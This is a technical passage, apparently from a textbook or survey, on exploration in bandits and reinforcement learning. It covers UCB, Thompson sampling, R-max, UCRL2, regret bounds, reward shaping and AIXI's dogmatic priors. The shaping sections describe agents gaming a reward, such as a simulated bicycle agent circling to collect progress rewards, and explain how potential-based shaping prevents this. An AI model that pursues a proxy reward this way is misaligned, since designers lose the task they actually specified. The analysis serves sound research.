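where lossₜ is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the one chosen in round t. They prove that, for an optimal agent, this average approaches zero as γ approaches 1, whatever the true success rates are. The agent's prior beliefs must be spread suitably over all the possible rates. Without that condition the result can fail. Fudenberg and He give an example in which the prior puts a positive probability on one exact value, and every optimal agent then plays an inferior arm forever for some true success rate.

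### The same choice scored by regret

The impatient agent loses little discounted reward by never trying the unknown arm. It expects a discounted total of 7.2 from the sure arm, while an agent that knew θ from the start would expect 7.59. Without discounting, the same behaviour loses an average of 392 over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 1,400 if the unknown arm is better. The expected loss is the same in every round, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

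Villar and colleagues note that a learner must keep trying every arm forever if its average regret per round is to fall to zero for every possible set of success rates. Any finite run of bad results could have come from a good arm, so a learner that permanently drops an arm after such a run has a positive probability of dropping the best one.

These repeated trials can become rare enough to cost little. In 1985, Lai and Robbins established how rare. Their lower bound applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. It needs this condition because a learner that always played the first arm would have no regret whenever that arm happened to be best. If the best arm succeeds with probability p\* and a worse arm with probability p, the expected number of trials of the worse arm is, for large T, at least about

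ln T / KL(p, p\*)

where

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each trial provides on average that an arm's success rate is p rather than q. If the rate were really q, n trials would look like typical results from rate p with probability roughly e^(−n·KL(p, q)). Wrongly dropping the best arm can add regret proportional to T, so the learner must keep the probability of that error to about 1/T. Solving e^(−n·KL(p, q)) = 1/T for n gives the number of trials in the bound.

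For arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, KL(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, so the worse arm must be tried about 49 ln T times. Over 10,000 rounds this is about 451 trials, and since each loses 0.1 in expected reward, regret is about 45. On the same arms, the greedy learner's expected loss from one kind of unlucky start was 200. Over a million rounds, the formula gives a regret of only 68.

These figures are a guide to long runs and aren't guaranteed to hold at a particular T. For example, over 100 rounds the same formula would require 226 trials of the worse arm, which is more than the total number of rounds.

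### A bonus from a confidence interval

A confidence interval shows how large a bonus the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule should add to each arm's average reward. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true mean exceeds the average of n rewards by more than b with probability at most e^(−2nb²). Setting this probability to 1/t⁴ in round t gives

b = √(2 ln t / n)

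The error probability 1/t⁴ falls so quickly that the expected number of misleading confidence bounds stays finite even over an unlimited run.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that, with two arms whose means differ by Δ, the expected regret of this rule is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

In the proof, once both confidence bounds hold, the learner plays the worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus is at least Δ. For arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 737. This bound is weak, since always playing the worse arm would lose only 1,000. The rule normally does much better. If both averages were at their true values, the two arms' scores would be equal after about 880 trials of the worse arm, for a regret of about 88.

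An arm's bonus grows whenever the learner isn't pulling it, because ln t rises while n stays the same. Suppose a UCB learner chooses between the unknown arm and the sure 0.72, which needs no bonus. The patient Gittins agent would leave the unknown arm forever after the first failure, but the UCB learner, after 20 failures and no successes, tries it again once the run passes about round 180. After 30 failures it does so around round 2,400, and after 40 around round 32,000.

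A Bayesian version takes the confidence bound directly from the agent's beliefs. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) describes a form in which each arm's score is a high percentile of the agent's belief distribution over that arm's mean reward. The percentile rises towards 100 as the run continues. Both versions assume a stationary problem, so old observations can distort the scores if an arm changes.

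### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed a different approach in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. Each round, it draws a rate at random from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result.

If each arm either succeeds or fails, and the learner initially considers every success rate equally likely, its beliefs about an arm's success rate after S successes and F failures follow a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. This distribution is wide for an arm with few trials, so a random draw from it is sometimes high even if the arm's record is poor.

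When the alternative is a sure 0.72, the learner tries the unknown arm with the probability it currently assigns to θ being above 0.72. This probability starts at 28%. A success in the first try raises it to 48%, while a failure lowers it to 0.28², or about 8%. After five failures and no successes it is 0.28⁶, so the learner tries the arm about once every 2,000 rounds. The probability never reaches zero, so the learner eventually retries a good arm that starts badly.

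Agrawal and Goyal proved in 2013 that, for success-or-failure arms, Thompson sampling's regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound in its leading term. For the arms of 0.6 and 0.5, regret grows like 4.9 ln T in the long run. Fudenberg and He also cite bounds by Bubeck and Liu and by Russo and Van Roy on regret averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. These results show that Thompson sampling does well on regret, but not that it maximizes discounted reward, since its repeated trials of doubtful arms may give up more discounted reward than they gain. Thompson sampling also extends to general environments, where the learner draws a complete model instead of a success rate.

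### A clinical trial under both scores

Villar and colleagues compared these rules in a simulated trial of 148 patients and two treatments with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. They repeated the trial 10,000 times and measured its statistical power, the probability that it would detect the better treatment's advantage. Their modified Thompson rule starts with equal randomisation and gradually moves towards the treatment that looks better.

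| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| Gittins index, discount factor 0.99 | 86% | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 0.80 |
| Modified Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 0.80 |
| Gittins index with shrinking random noise | 71% | 65.5 | 0.79 |

The Gittins rule came within four successes of the 74 expected if every patient had received the better treatment. It achieved this by giving only about 19 patients the worse treatment, too few for a reliable comparison. UCB had about four fewer successes than the Gittins rule but more than twice the statistical power.

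Adding random noise to the Gittins index had a similar effect. The noise shrinks as an arm's record grows but never disappears, so the learner keeps trying every arm. This restores the long-run learning that discounting removes, but it led to about five fewer successes in the trial. The comparison covers one pair of success rates and a short run, so it does not establish how the rules rank in general.

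### Choosing arms for their information

UCB and Thompson sampling usually try an arm because it might be the best one, so they can miss an arm that is valuable only for what it reveals. Suppose one of 16 doors gives a reward of 1 each time the agent opens it, and the other doors give nothing. The agent can also consult a guide, which gives no reward but reveals the right door. Thompson sampling never consults the guide, because the guide can never be the most rewarding option. It opens 7.5 wrong doors on average before finding the right one, whereas consulting the guide would give up only one round's reward.

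Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed, compares the cost of an action with what the agent expects to learn from it. In each round it chooses the probabilities of playing the arms so as to minimise

(expected regret this round)² / expected information gain

The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which arm is best. Opening a random door has an expected regret of 15/16 and an information gain of 0.23, so its ratio of squared regret to information gain is about 3.8. Consulting the guide has a regret of 1 but an information gain of ln 16 = 2.77, so its ratio is 0.36. Because the guide's ratio is lower, the agent consults the guide first and then opens the right door every time after that.

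If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the expected regret in each round is at most the square root of the product of Ψ and that round's information gain, because the ratio uses squared regret. These gains add up to at most H, the initial entropy of the agent's beliefs about which arm is best. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected total regret over T rounds, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, is at most √(Ψ·H·T).

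Cohen and Treetanthiploet tested a version of information-directed sampling that measures information about all the arms' rewards, not just about which arm is best. In 1,000 simulations with 50 arms, one of which also revealed the others' rewards, this version and their own method did much better than the other rules. But information-directed sampling took so much computation that they left it out of another test, in which the arms' rewards were linked.

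Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to explore. If the agent sees an uncertain arm's rewards whether or not it plays that arm, playing it brings no extra information, and a bonus for uncertainty only distorts the choice. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling can also explore too late, since neither depends on how many rounds remain.

### Settling for "good enough"

Finding the best arm is not always worth the effort. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that meets a chosen standard instead of searching for the best one. A discounting agent does something similar when it stays with a sure payment above the index of every untested arm, though a satisficing agent sets the standard directly.

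Suppose a learner needs an arm with a success rate of at least 0.55, and the two arms again have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The learner tries each arm once, then stays with an arm as long as that arm's average is at least 0.55. If the average falls below 0.55, the learner switches to the other arm, provided that arm's average is at least 0.55. If both averages are below 0.55, the learner tries each arm once more.

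By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse arm's average after n trials is 0.55 or more with probability at most e^(−0.005n). Summing these probabilities over all n shows that this happens after fewer than 200 trials on average. The same bound holds for the number of trials after which the better arm's average is below 0.55. The learner therefore plays the worse arm at most about 400 times on average, and its expected regret is at most about 40, however long the run lasts.

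The Lai–Robbins bound grows without limit on these arms, but it applies only to learners that do well on every problem, and this one does not. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, it could settle on the worse arm and lose an average of 0.3 per round forever. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, neither arm would meet the standard for long, so the learner would keep switching between them and lose about 0.05 per round. A standard of 0.55 reduces exploration only if there is reason to expect that some arm will meet it, and if missing the extra reward from a better arm is acceptable.

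## Exploration bonuses when rewards lie many steps away

A bandit learner can try any arm in the next round. But when actions change the agent's situation, an untested option may be many steps away, and the steps leading to it may bring no reward.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a chain of N states, numbered 1 to N. Each episode starts in state 1 and lasts N steps, and at each step the agent moves forward or back. Moving back in state 1 leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0.01. Moving forward in state N gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives any reward. With N = 20, an agent that stays in state 1 earns 0.2 per episode, while one that always moves forward earns 1. If the agent moves back even once, the episode ends before it can collect the large reward.

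An agent that picks each direction with probability 1/2 collects the large reward with probability (1/2)^N, so finding that reward takes 2^N episodes on average. That is about a million episodes for N = 20 and about 10^15 for N = 50.

A greedy learner does worse. If it starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and breaks ties at random, then once it has moved back in state 1 and received 0.01, it prefers that action to moving forward and stays in state 1 for good. It estimates the small reward correctly but never learns the rest of the chain. The epsilon-greedy rule hardly helps. With ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers moving back in every state moves forward with probability 0.05 at each step, so it completes the chain in about one episode in 10^26.

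*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proves that on a similar chain the regret of epsilon-greedy exploration grows exponentially with the number of states, whichever features the learner uses to generalise between them. Looking for information only one step ahead isn't enough either. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat that receives a small penalty for each move towards a chest, which is equally likely to contain treasure or a bomb. Once an agent that looks one step ahead knows what its actions do in the first state, it would get a penalty and no immediate information from another move towards the chest, so it may never set out. An agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise finds the best policy within N episodes. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration"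 for considering what an action will allow the agent to learn later.

### Treating unknown states as maximally rewarding

In 1998, Kearns and Singh published the first algorithm that provably learns near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their algorithm, E³, chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) removed the need for that explicit choice.

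An R-max agent starts with a model in which every action gives the maximum possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state that gives R_max forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model and records what happens. When it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the pair's initial entry in the model with what it has observed, and plans again.

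The chain has no randomness, so one trial makes a state-action pair known. After the agent has received 0.01 for moving back in state 1, its model still predicts a reward of 1 at every step if it moves forward, so it moves forward. In each episode, the agent either tries at least one of the 40 pairs for the first time or follows the best plan. At most 40 episodes therefore fall short of the best result, whereas random exploration needs about a million episodes just to find the large reward.

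The general proof uses the same argument. The optimistic model predicts a return at least about as high as the best policy can achieve. If the agent's plan stays among known pairs, this prediction is roughly accurate, so the agent does nearly as well as possible. Otherwise, the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair, which can happen only a limited number of times before all pairs are known.

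Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with N states and k actions, the agent's expected average reward comes within 2ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here T is the time the best policy needs to come within ε of its long-run average reward. The number of steps can still be very large, because the proof requires more than (4NT·R_max/ε)³ trials of a state-action pair before that pair counts as known. With N = T = 20, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10^15 trials of each pair.

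### A bonus that shrinks with each trial

R-max treats a pair as completely unknown until its last required trial. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a bonus that shrinks gradually instead. Their agent gives each action a in state s the value

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

where R̂ is the average observed reward, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, n is the number of trials, and β sets the size of the bonus. The sum runs over next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

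The last term resembles the UCB bonus for bandits, but the equation also passes it back to earlier states. Suppose the chain runs without episodes, γ is 0.95, β is 1, and the agent has never moved forward from state 20. The algorithm gives an untried action the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ) = 20. State 1 is 19 steps away, so the untried action is worth 0.95¹⁹ × 20 = 7.5 there, even without the bonuses along the way. Staying in state 1 is worth (0.01 + 1/√n)/0.05 after n trials, which is 10.2 after four trials but only 6.9 after nine, so the agent soon leaves for the far end.

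Strehl and Littman count the steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. With S states and A actions, and a suitable β, the number of such steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

leaving out logarithmic factors. R-max has the same bound. The best lower bound they knew of, which Kakade proved, is of the order of SA/(ε(1 − γ)). With 20 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the two expressions differ by a factor of about six billion. *Model-based reinforcement learning* removes one factor of S from the upper bound with a slightly modified R-max.

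Algorithms with the same worst-case bound can behave differently in practice. In a bandit, which has only one state, R-max gives every arm the full number of trials. An agent with a shrinking bonus can drop a clearly inferior arm much earlier, because the arm's average reward plus its bonus soon falls below the value of a better arm.

### Confidence sets over whole models

When no episode ends to bring the agent back to the start, the agent may need many steps to return from a bad exploratory move. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty by the diameter D. For each pair of states, they take the expected travel time under the fastest policy for that trip, and D is the longest of these times. The chain of 20 states has a diameter of 19. If an action leads somewhere from which the agent can't return, D is infinite and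 their regret bound gives no guarantee.

The UCRL2 algorithm keeps a range of plausible mean rewards for each state-action pair, along with a set of plausible probabilities for the next state. Together these define a set of models that contains the true one with high probability. UCRL2 looks for the model in this set that allows the highest average reward and computes a near-optimal policy for it. The agent follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some state-action pair, then updates the set and plans again. This rule gives the agent time to reach distant states before its plan changes.

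With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

For any algorithm, there is also an environment in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that T is large enough and the environment isn't too small. Apart from constants and the logarithm, the upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of √(DS). The upper bound is loose for small problems. Regret can't exceed T because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but for the 20-state chain with δ = 0.05, the upper bound falls below T only after about nine billion steps.

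Jaksch and colleagues also analyze environments that change a fixed number of times. If UCRL2 restarts on a suitable schedule, its regret grows like T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √T.

### One sampled model per episode

In 2000, Strens extended Thompson sampling from bandit arms to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete model at random from its current beliefs, computes the best policy for that model, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates its beliefs with what it has seen.

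The agent must use the same model for the whole episode. Suppose an agent on the 20-state chain knows how the moves work but considers it equally likely that the far end gives a reward of 1 or 0. If it draws one model per episode, it walks to the end in half of its episodes, so it learns the actual reward after two episodes on average. If it drew a new model at every step, it would reach the end only after drawing the model with the reward 20 times in a row, which would again take about a million episodes.

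*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a regret bound for posterior sampling of order τS√(AT), where τ is the episode length and T is the total number of steps. The bound is on Bayesian regret, which averages over the environments that the agent's prior beliefs allow. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), Osband and Van Roy improved the bound and found in simulations that posterior sampling did far better than UCRL2. An optimistic agent that sets its bonuses separately for each state can waste data, because it acts as if all its uncertain estimates will turn out well at once.

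Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a tighter bound that holds for any prior. Over K episodes of H steps each, the Bayesian regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAK) + H²S²A

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound for the hardest prior. Earlier proofs that came close needed restrictions on the prior, such as independent beliefs about different parts of the environment. The new result also covers an agent that, for example, expects two corridors to work in the same way and learns about both by trying one.

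The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled model and the true environment have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The expected regret in an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the reward the sampled model predicts for the agent's policy and the reward the policy actually receives. To bound the regret, it is enough to show that these prediction errors shrink quickly as data accumulate.

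*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a small average regret does not rule out a large regret in a particular environment. Modified versions of posterior sampling that add optimism do have worst-case guarantees. Exact sampling can also be hard to compute for a complicated prior.

For environments with too many states to list, Osband and colleagues randomise the agent's value estimates instead of its model. The agent adds random noise to its past data, fits a value function to the result, and chooses the actions with the highest estimated value. Where data are scarce, the noise changes the estimates a lot and sometimes makes a neglected route look attractive. The method also works with neural networks.

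### How close the bounds now are

In episodic problems, the lower bound on worst-case regret is also of order √(H³SAK) when the rewards and transition probabilities can differ at each of the H steps. Since 2017, optimistic algorithms have matched this bound up to logarithmic factors by using bonuses that depend on the variance of future reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why using the variance helps. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most about H², and the contributions from all the steps together cannot exceed that. Bounding each step's contribution separately by H² would give a total of H³ and a regret bound √H times larger.

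Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the leading term. Earlier bonuses contained a factor such as log(K/δ), which stayed the same however often the agent had tried an action. The new bonus has a logarithm that shrinks as the number of trials grows. Some value estimates can then fall below the true values, which earlier proofs had ruled out with high probability, so the new proof bounds the total cost of these underestimates. The expected regret is at most of the order of

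√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)²

The first term is optimal up to a constant factor, but the second can remain larger for a very long time. With H = S = 20 and A = 2, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger for more than 10^14 episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the data an algorithm needs before it reaches the optimal rate its burn-in cost. The paper's algorithm matches the lower bound for every number of episodes, but only up to logarithmic factors.

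Burn-in has been an even larger problem in UCRL2's setting, where nothing resets the agent. Later bounds there replace the diameter with the span, which measures how much the agent's total reward can depend on where it starts. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first computationally practical algorithm that reaches the optimal rate without knowing the span h in advance. But it is guaranteed to reach that rate only after about h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. Even with h = 1, S = 20 states and A = 2 actions, this is about 10⁵⁸ steps.

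*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the burn-in to about hS³A steps if the agent is given the span and h²S³A if it isn't. With h = 10 and the same numbers of states and actions, these are 160,000 and 1.6 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that some penalty for not having the span is unavoidable. When the agent is given the span, regret hardly grows with time in an environment without randomness, such as the chain.

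### When the bonus becomes the task

In these algorithms, the bonus affects only how the agent plans. If a designer instead adds the bonus to the reward, and the bonus never fades, the agent can end up pursuing it rather than the task.

Suppose moving back in state 1 of the 20-state chain earns a permanent bonus of 0.05 on top of its ordinary reward of 0.01. Staying there is then worth 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 per episode, more than the 1 that the agent gets for reaching the far end. Even an agent with a perfect model would stay, and more exploration wouldn't change that. If the bonus is instead 1/√n, it falls to 0.04 after 625 trials, when staying is worth the same as reaching the far end. After that, the far end is the better choice, even without a bonus for moving forward.

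Strehl and Littman's bonus doesn't fade completely, because their algorithm stops counting after m trials of a state-action pair. They choose m large enough that the leftover bonus changes the estimated values by at most a quarter of the permitted error ε.

Counting also becomes less useful in large environments, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Designers then often estimate novelty with a model of how common each state is, or base the bonus on prediction error. Prediction error may not fade if the environment is noisy.

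### Rewards for progress

A designer who knows roughly where the goal is can reward progress towards it, which is called reward shaping. However, the agent can learn to collect this reward instead of completing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer, with no penalty for moving away. The agent rode in circles near the start and collected the reward repeatedly.

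Suppose an agent riding a bicycle loses 1 point per step, gains 3 for moving closer to the goal and gains 100 for reaching it. If every second step of a circle brings the bicycle closer, the rewards for circling alternate between 2 and −1. With a discount factor of 0.999, circling forever gives a total discounted reward of about 501, while riding straight to a goal ten steps away gives about 119.

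Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the added rewards is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, as long as the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so the agent's choices can't affect it. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In an episode that ends, the potential must be zero after the last step so that no other term remains.

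For the bicycle, the potential could be −3 times the number of steps to the goal. Moving a step closer then adds about 3 to the reward and moving a step away subtracts about 3, so the shaping rewards nearly cancel when the agent rides in a circle, and it still loses 1 per step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward for transitions changes the best policy in some environments. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the cancelling transformation to Porteus in 1975 and cite Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 extension to potentials that change over time. A bonus based on trial counts generally doesn't have this cancelling form, so it has to fade to restore the original task.

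On the chain, with no discounting, a potential of 0.05 × (k − 1) in state k adds 0.05 to the reward for each forward step between states. The last step of the episode subtracts whatever the agent has gained this way, so completing the chain is still worth 1 and staying in state 1 is still worth 0.2. The agent now gets a signal after one forward step instead of 20. But a greedy learner that moves back first still gets 0.01, which is more than its estimate of 0 for moving forward, so it keeps moving back and never discovers the extra reward.

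Shaping can also produce optimism. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Suppose the task never ends and every state has potential 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible discounted total when no reward exceeds 1. Shaping then adds −1 to every reward. Moving back in state 1 now gives a reward of −0.99, which is worse than the initial estimate of 0 for moving forward, so even a greedy learner tries moving forward. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the best policy here, but it makes untested actions look better than tested ones.

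### Exploring before the reward is known

Designers often revise a reward after seeing what an agent does with it. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) points out that a designer may train agents on several rewards in succession. If an agent explores only the parts of the environment that look useful for the current reward, the data it collects may be of little help for the next one.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) separates learning about the environment from pursuing a reward. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around and records what follows from each action but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data, without exploring further. The policy must be near-optimal even if an adversary chooses the reward function after seeing the data.

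An agent that has mapped all 40 state-action pairs of the chain can plan for a large reward in state 20, state 10 or anywhere else. In general, an agent must try every action enough times in every state that some policy can reach with non-negligible probability. It can ignore the other states, because no policy visits them often enough for their rewards to matter much.

The agent still needs a reason to visit distant states during the exploration phase. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the uncertainty bonus, divided by the episode length H, as the only reward in this phase. The bonus can't distract the agent from a task because the agent has no task yet, and the reward function it later receives doesn't include the bonus. However, the agent also explores places that turn out to be irrelevant, so much of this effort may be wasted if the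 designer needs a policy for only one known reward.

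## An ideal Bayesian agent that is afraid to experiment

Regret bounds for exploration bonuses assume that episodes restart or that the agent can get back from every state. If neither holds, experimenting can lead to a mistake that the agent can never undo, and an agent that expects such a mistake may never experiment. Much of the theory about these two dangers concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence.

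AIXI gives every computable environment ν a positive weight w(ν) and makes its predictions with the weighted mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

A standard weight for an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

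Program lengths depend on the programming language, but this matters little for pure prediction. Solomonoff's method, on which AIXI builds, makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it learns to predict those correctly, but its estimates for the actions it avoids can stay wrong forever.

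### A fear that the agent never tests

Suppose an agent's current policy pays 0.3 at every step. The agent considers two worlds possible. In the feared world, a single departure from the policy means a reward of 0 forever. In the generous world, it means a reward of 1 forever. If the agent believes in the feared world with probability p, departing has a value of

p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p

The agent therefore conforms whenever p is above 0.7. Conforming gives a reward of exactly 0.3 in both worlds, so the reward doesn't help the agent learn which world it is in. An agent that starts with p = 0.8 still has p = 0.8 after a million steps. If it is in the generous world, it misses out on 0.7 reward per step, or 7,000 over 10,000 steps.

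Patience doesn't help here, because both outcomes are permanent and the discount factor cancels out of the comparison. If the agent could go back to 0.3 after one disappointing step, it would try departing unless p were above 0.96 with a discount factor of 0.9, or above 0.996 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Leike and Hutter build this kind of fear into AIXI for any computable policy π. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They then form a new mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior:

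ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. A universal prior only has to give every computable environment a positive weight, with a total weight of at most 1. Since ξ already contains every computable environment, ξ′ also gives each of them a positive weight.

Let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. The feared environment copies ξ up to this point, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives ν a posterior probability of

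½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The history cancels out, so with ε = 0.2 the agent is 83% sure of the feared environment at the start and after any number of observations. It may still learn a lot about the world, because evidence shifts the weights inside ξ, but nothing it sees while conforming is evidence about what would happen if it stopped.

By the theorem, π's action is the only optimal one under ξ′ whenever the value of following π under ξ is above ε. Departing from π brings 0 in the feared environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε and therefore less than the value of following π.

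The agent can abandon π only if π's expected future reward becomes very low. With ε = 0.2, it keeps following a policy with a reward of 0.3. If that reward dropped to 0.1, and the agent expected a reward of 1 from departing if the feared environment weren't the real one, departing would be worth 0.17 and the agent would leave. With a smaller ε, π's value must fall further before the agent leaves. If the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, there are only finitely many possible histories, so π's value has a smallest positive level among them, and ε can be set below it. So for any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI with a finite lifetime follow that policy for its whole life.

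The feared environment resembles a decoy, since its predictions are wrong only for actions the agent doesn't take. But a greedy learner needs some bad luck to settle on a decoy, while AIXI keeps to the prescribed behavior from the first step, even though it plans ahead and accounts for the value of information.

### How much depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter describe these priors as "unlucky or adversarial". It is odd to put half of the total weight on an elaborate world built around one policy, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary priors behave this way. However, nobody has found a definition of a natural programming language that would rule such priors out.

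The same paper also describes the indifference prior, for an agent that lives m steps. It uses a programming language in which the first m bits of every program scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible values of those bits, the predicted rewards do not depend on what the agent does, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The language is contrived, because its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the language stays the same.

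These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the maximum score when the measure uses the same prior as AIXI, but can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different one.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study AIXI-like agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. They find that any deterministic policy is such an agent's best response under some set of dogmatic beliefs. These agents treat their own choices as evidence about the world, and the researchers warn that this may make dogmatic beliefs even harder to overcome.

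An agent can also stop experimenting without any dogma. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always pays 0.5. A risky one pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that the change never comes, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each step i, counting from 0. At the start, trying the risky action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should experiment. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 102/103 sure that the change will never come. Another trial is then worth at most

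(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and the comparison stays the same at every later step because the safe action reveals nothing. By the same calculation, a failed trial at step 9 would already end all experiments. If the change comes at step 200, the agent loses 0.5 per step from then on.

### Thompson sampling and asymptotic optimality

Thompson sampling avoids both kinds of stagnation because the agent samples one environment at a time and acts as if it were the real one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for environments that never restart. The agent samples a new environment after each effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted weight on future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, 99% of that weight lies in the next 44 steps.

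For every environment in the agent's list, they prove that

E[V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞

where V\*(hₜ) is the best value achievable from the history hₜ that the agent has reached, and V(hₜ) is the value of what the agent does. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It requires a countable list of environments that includes the true one. The proof uses the fact that the true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps testing the policy that is best for it. Any rival that promises more than it delivers loses its probability once the agent has tried it.

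In the two-world example with p = 0.8, the agent draws the generous world with probability 0.2 each time, so it departs after five draws on average. If the generous world is real, it then earns 1 forever.

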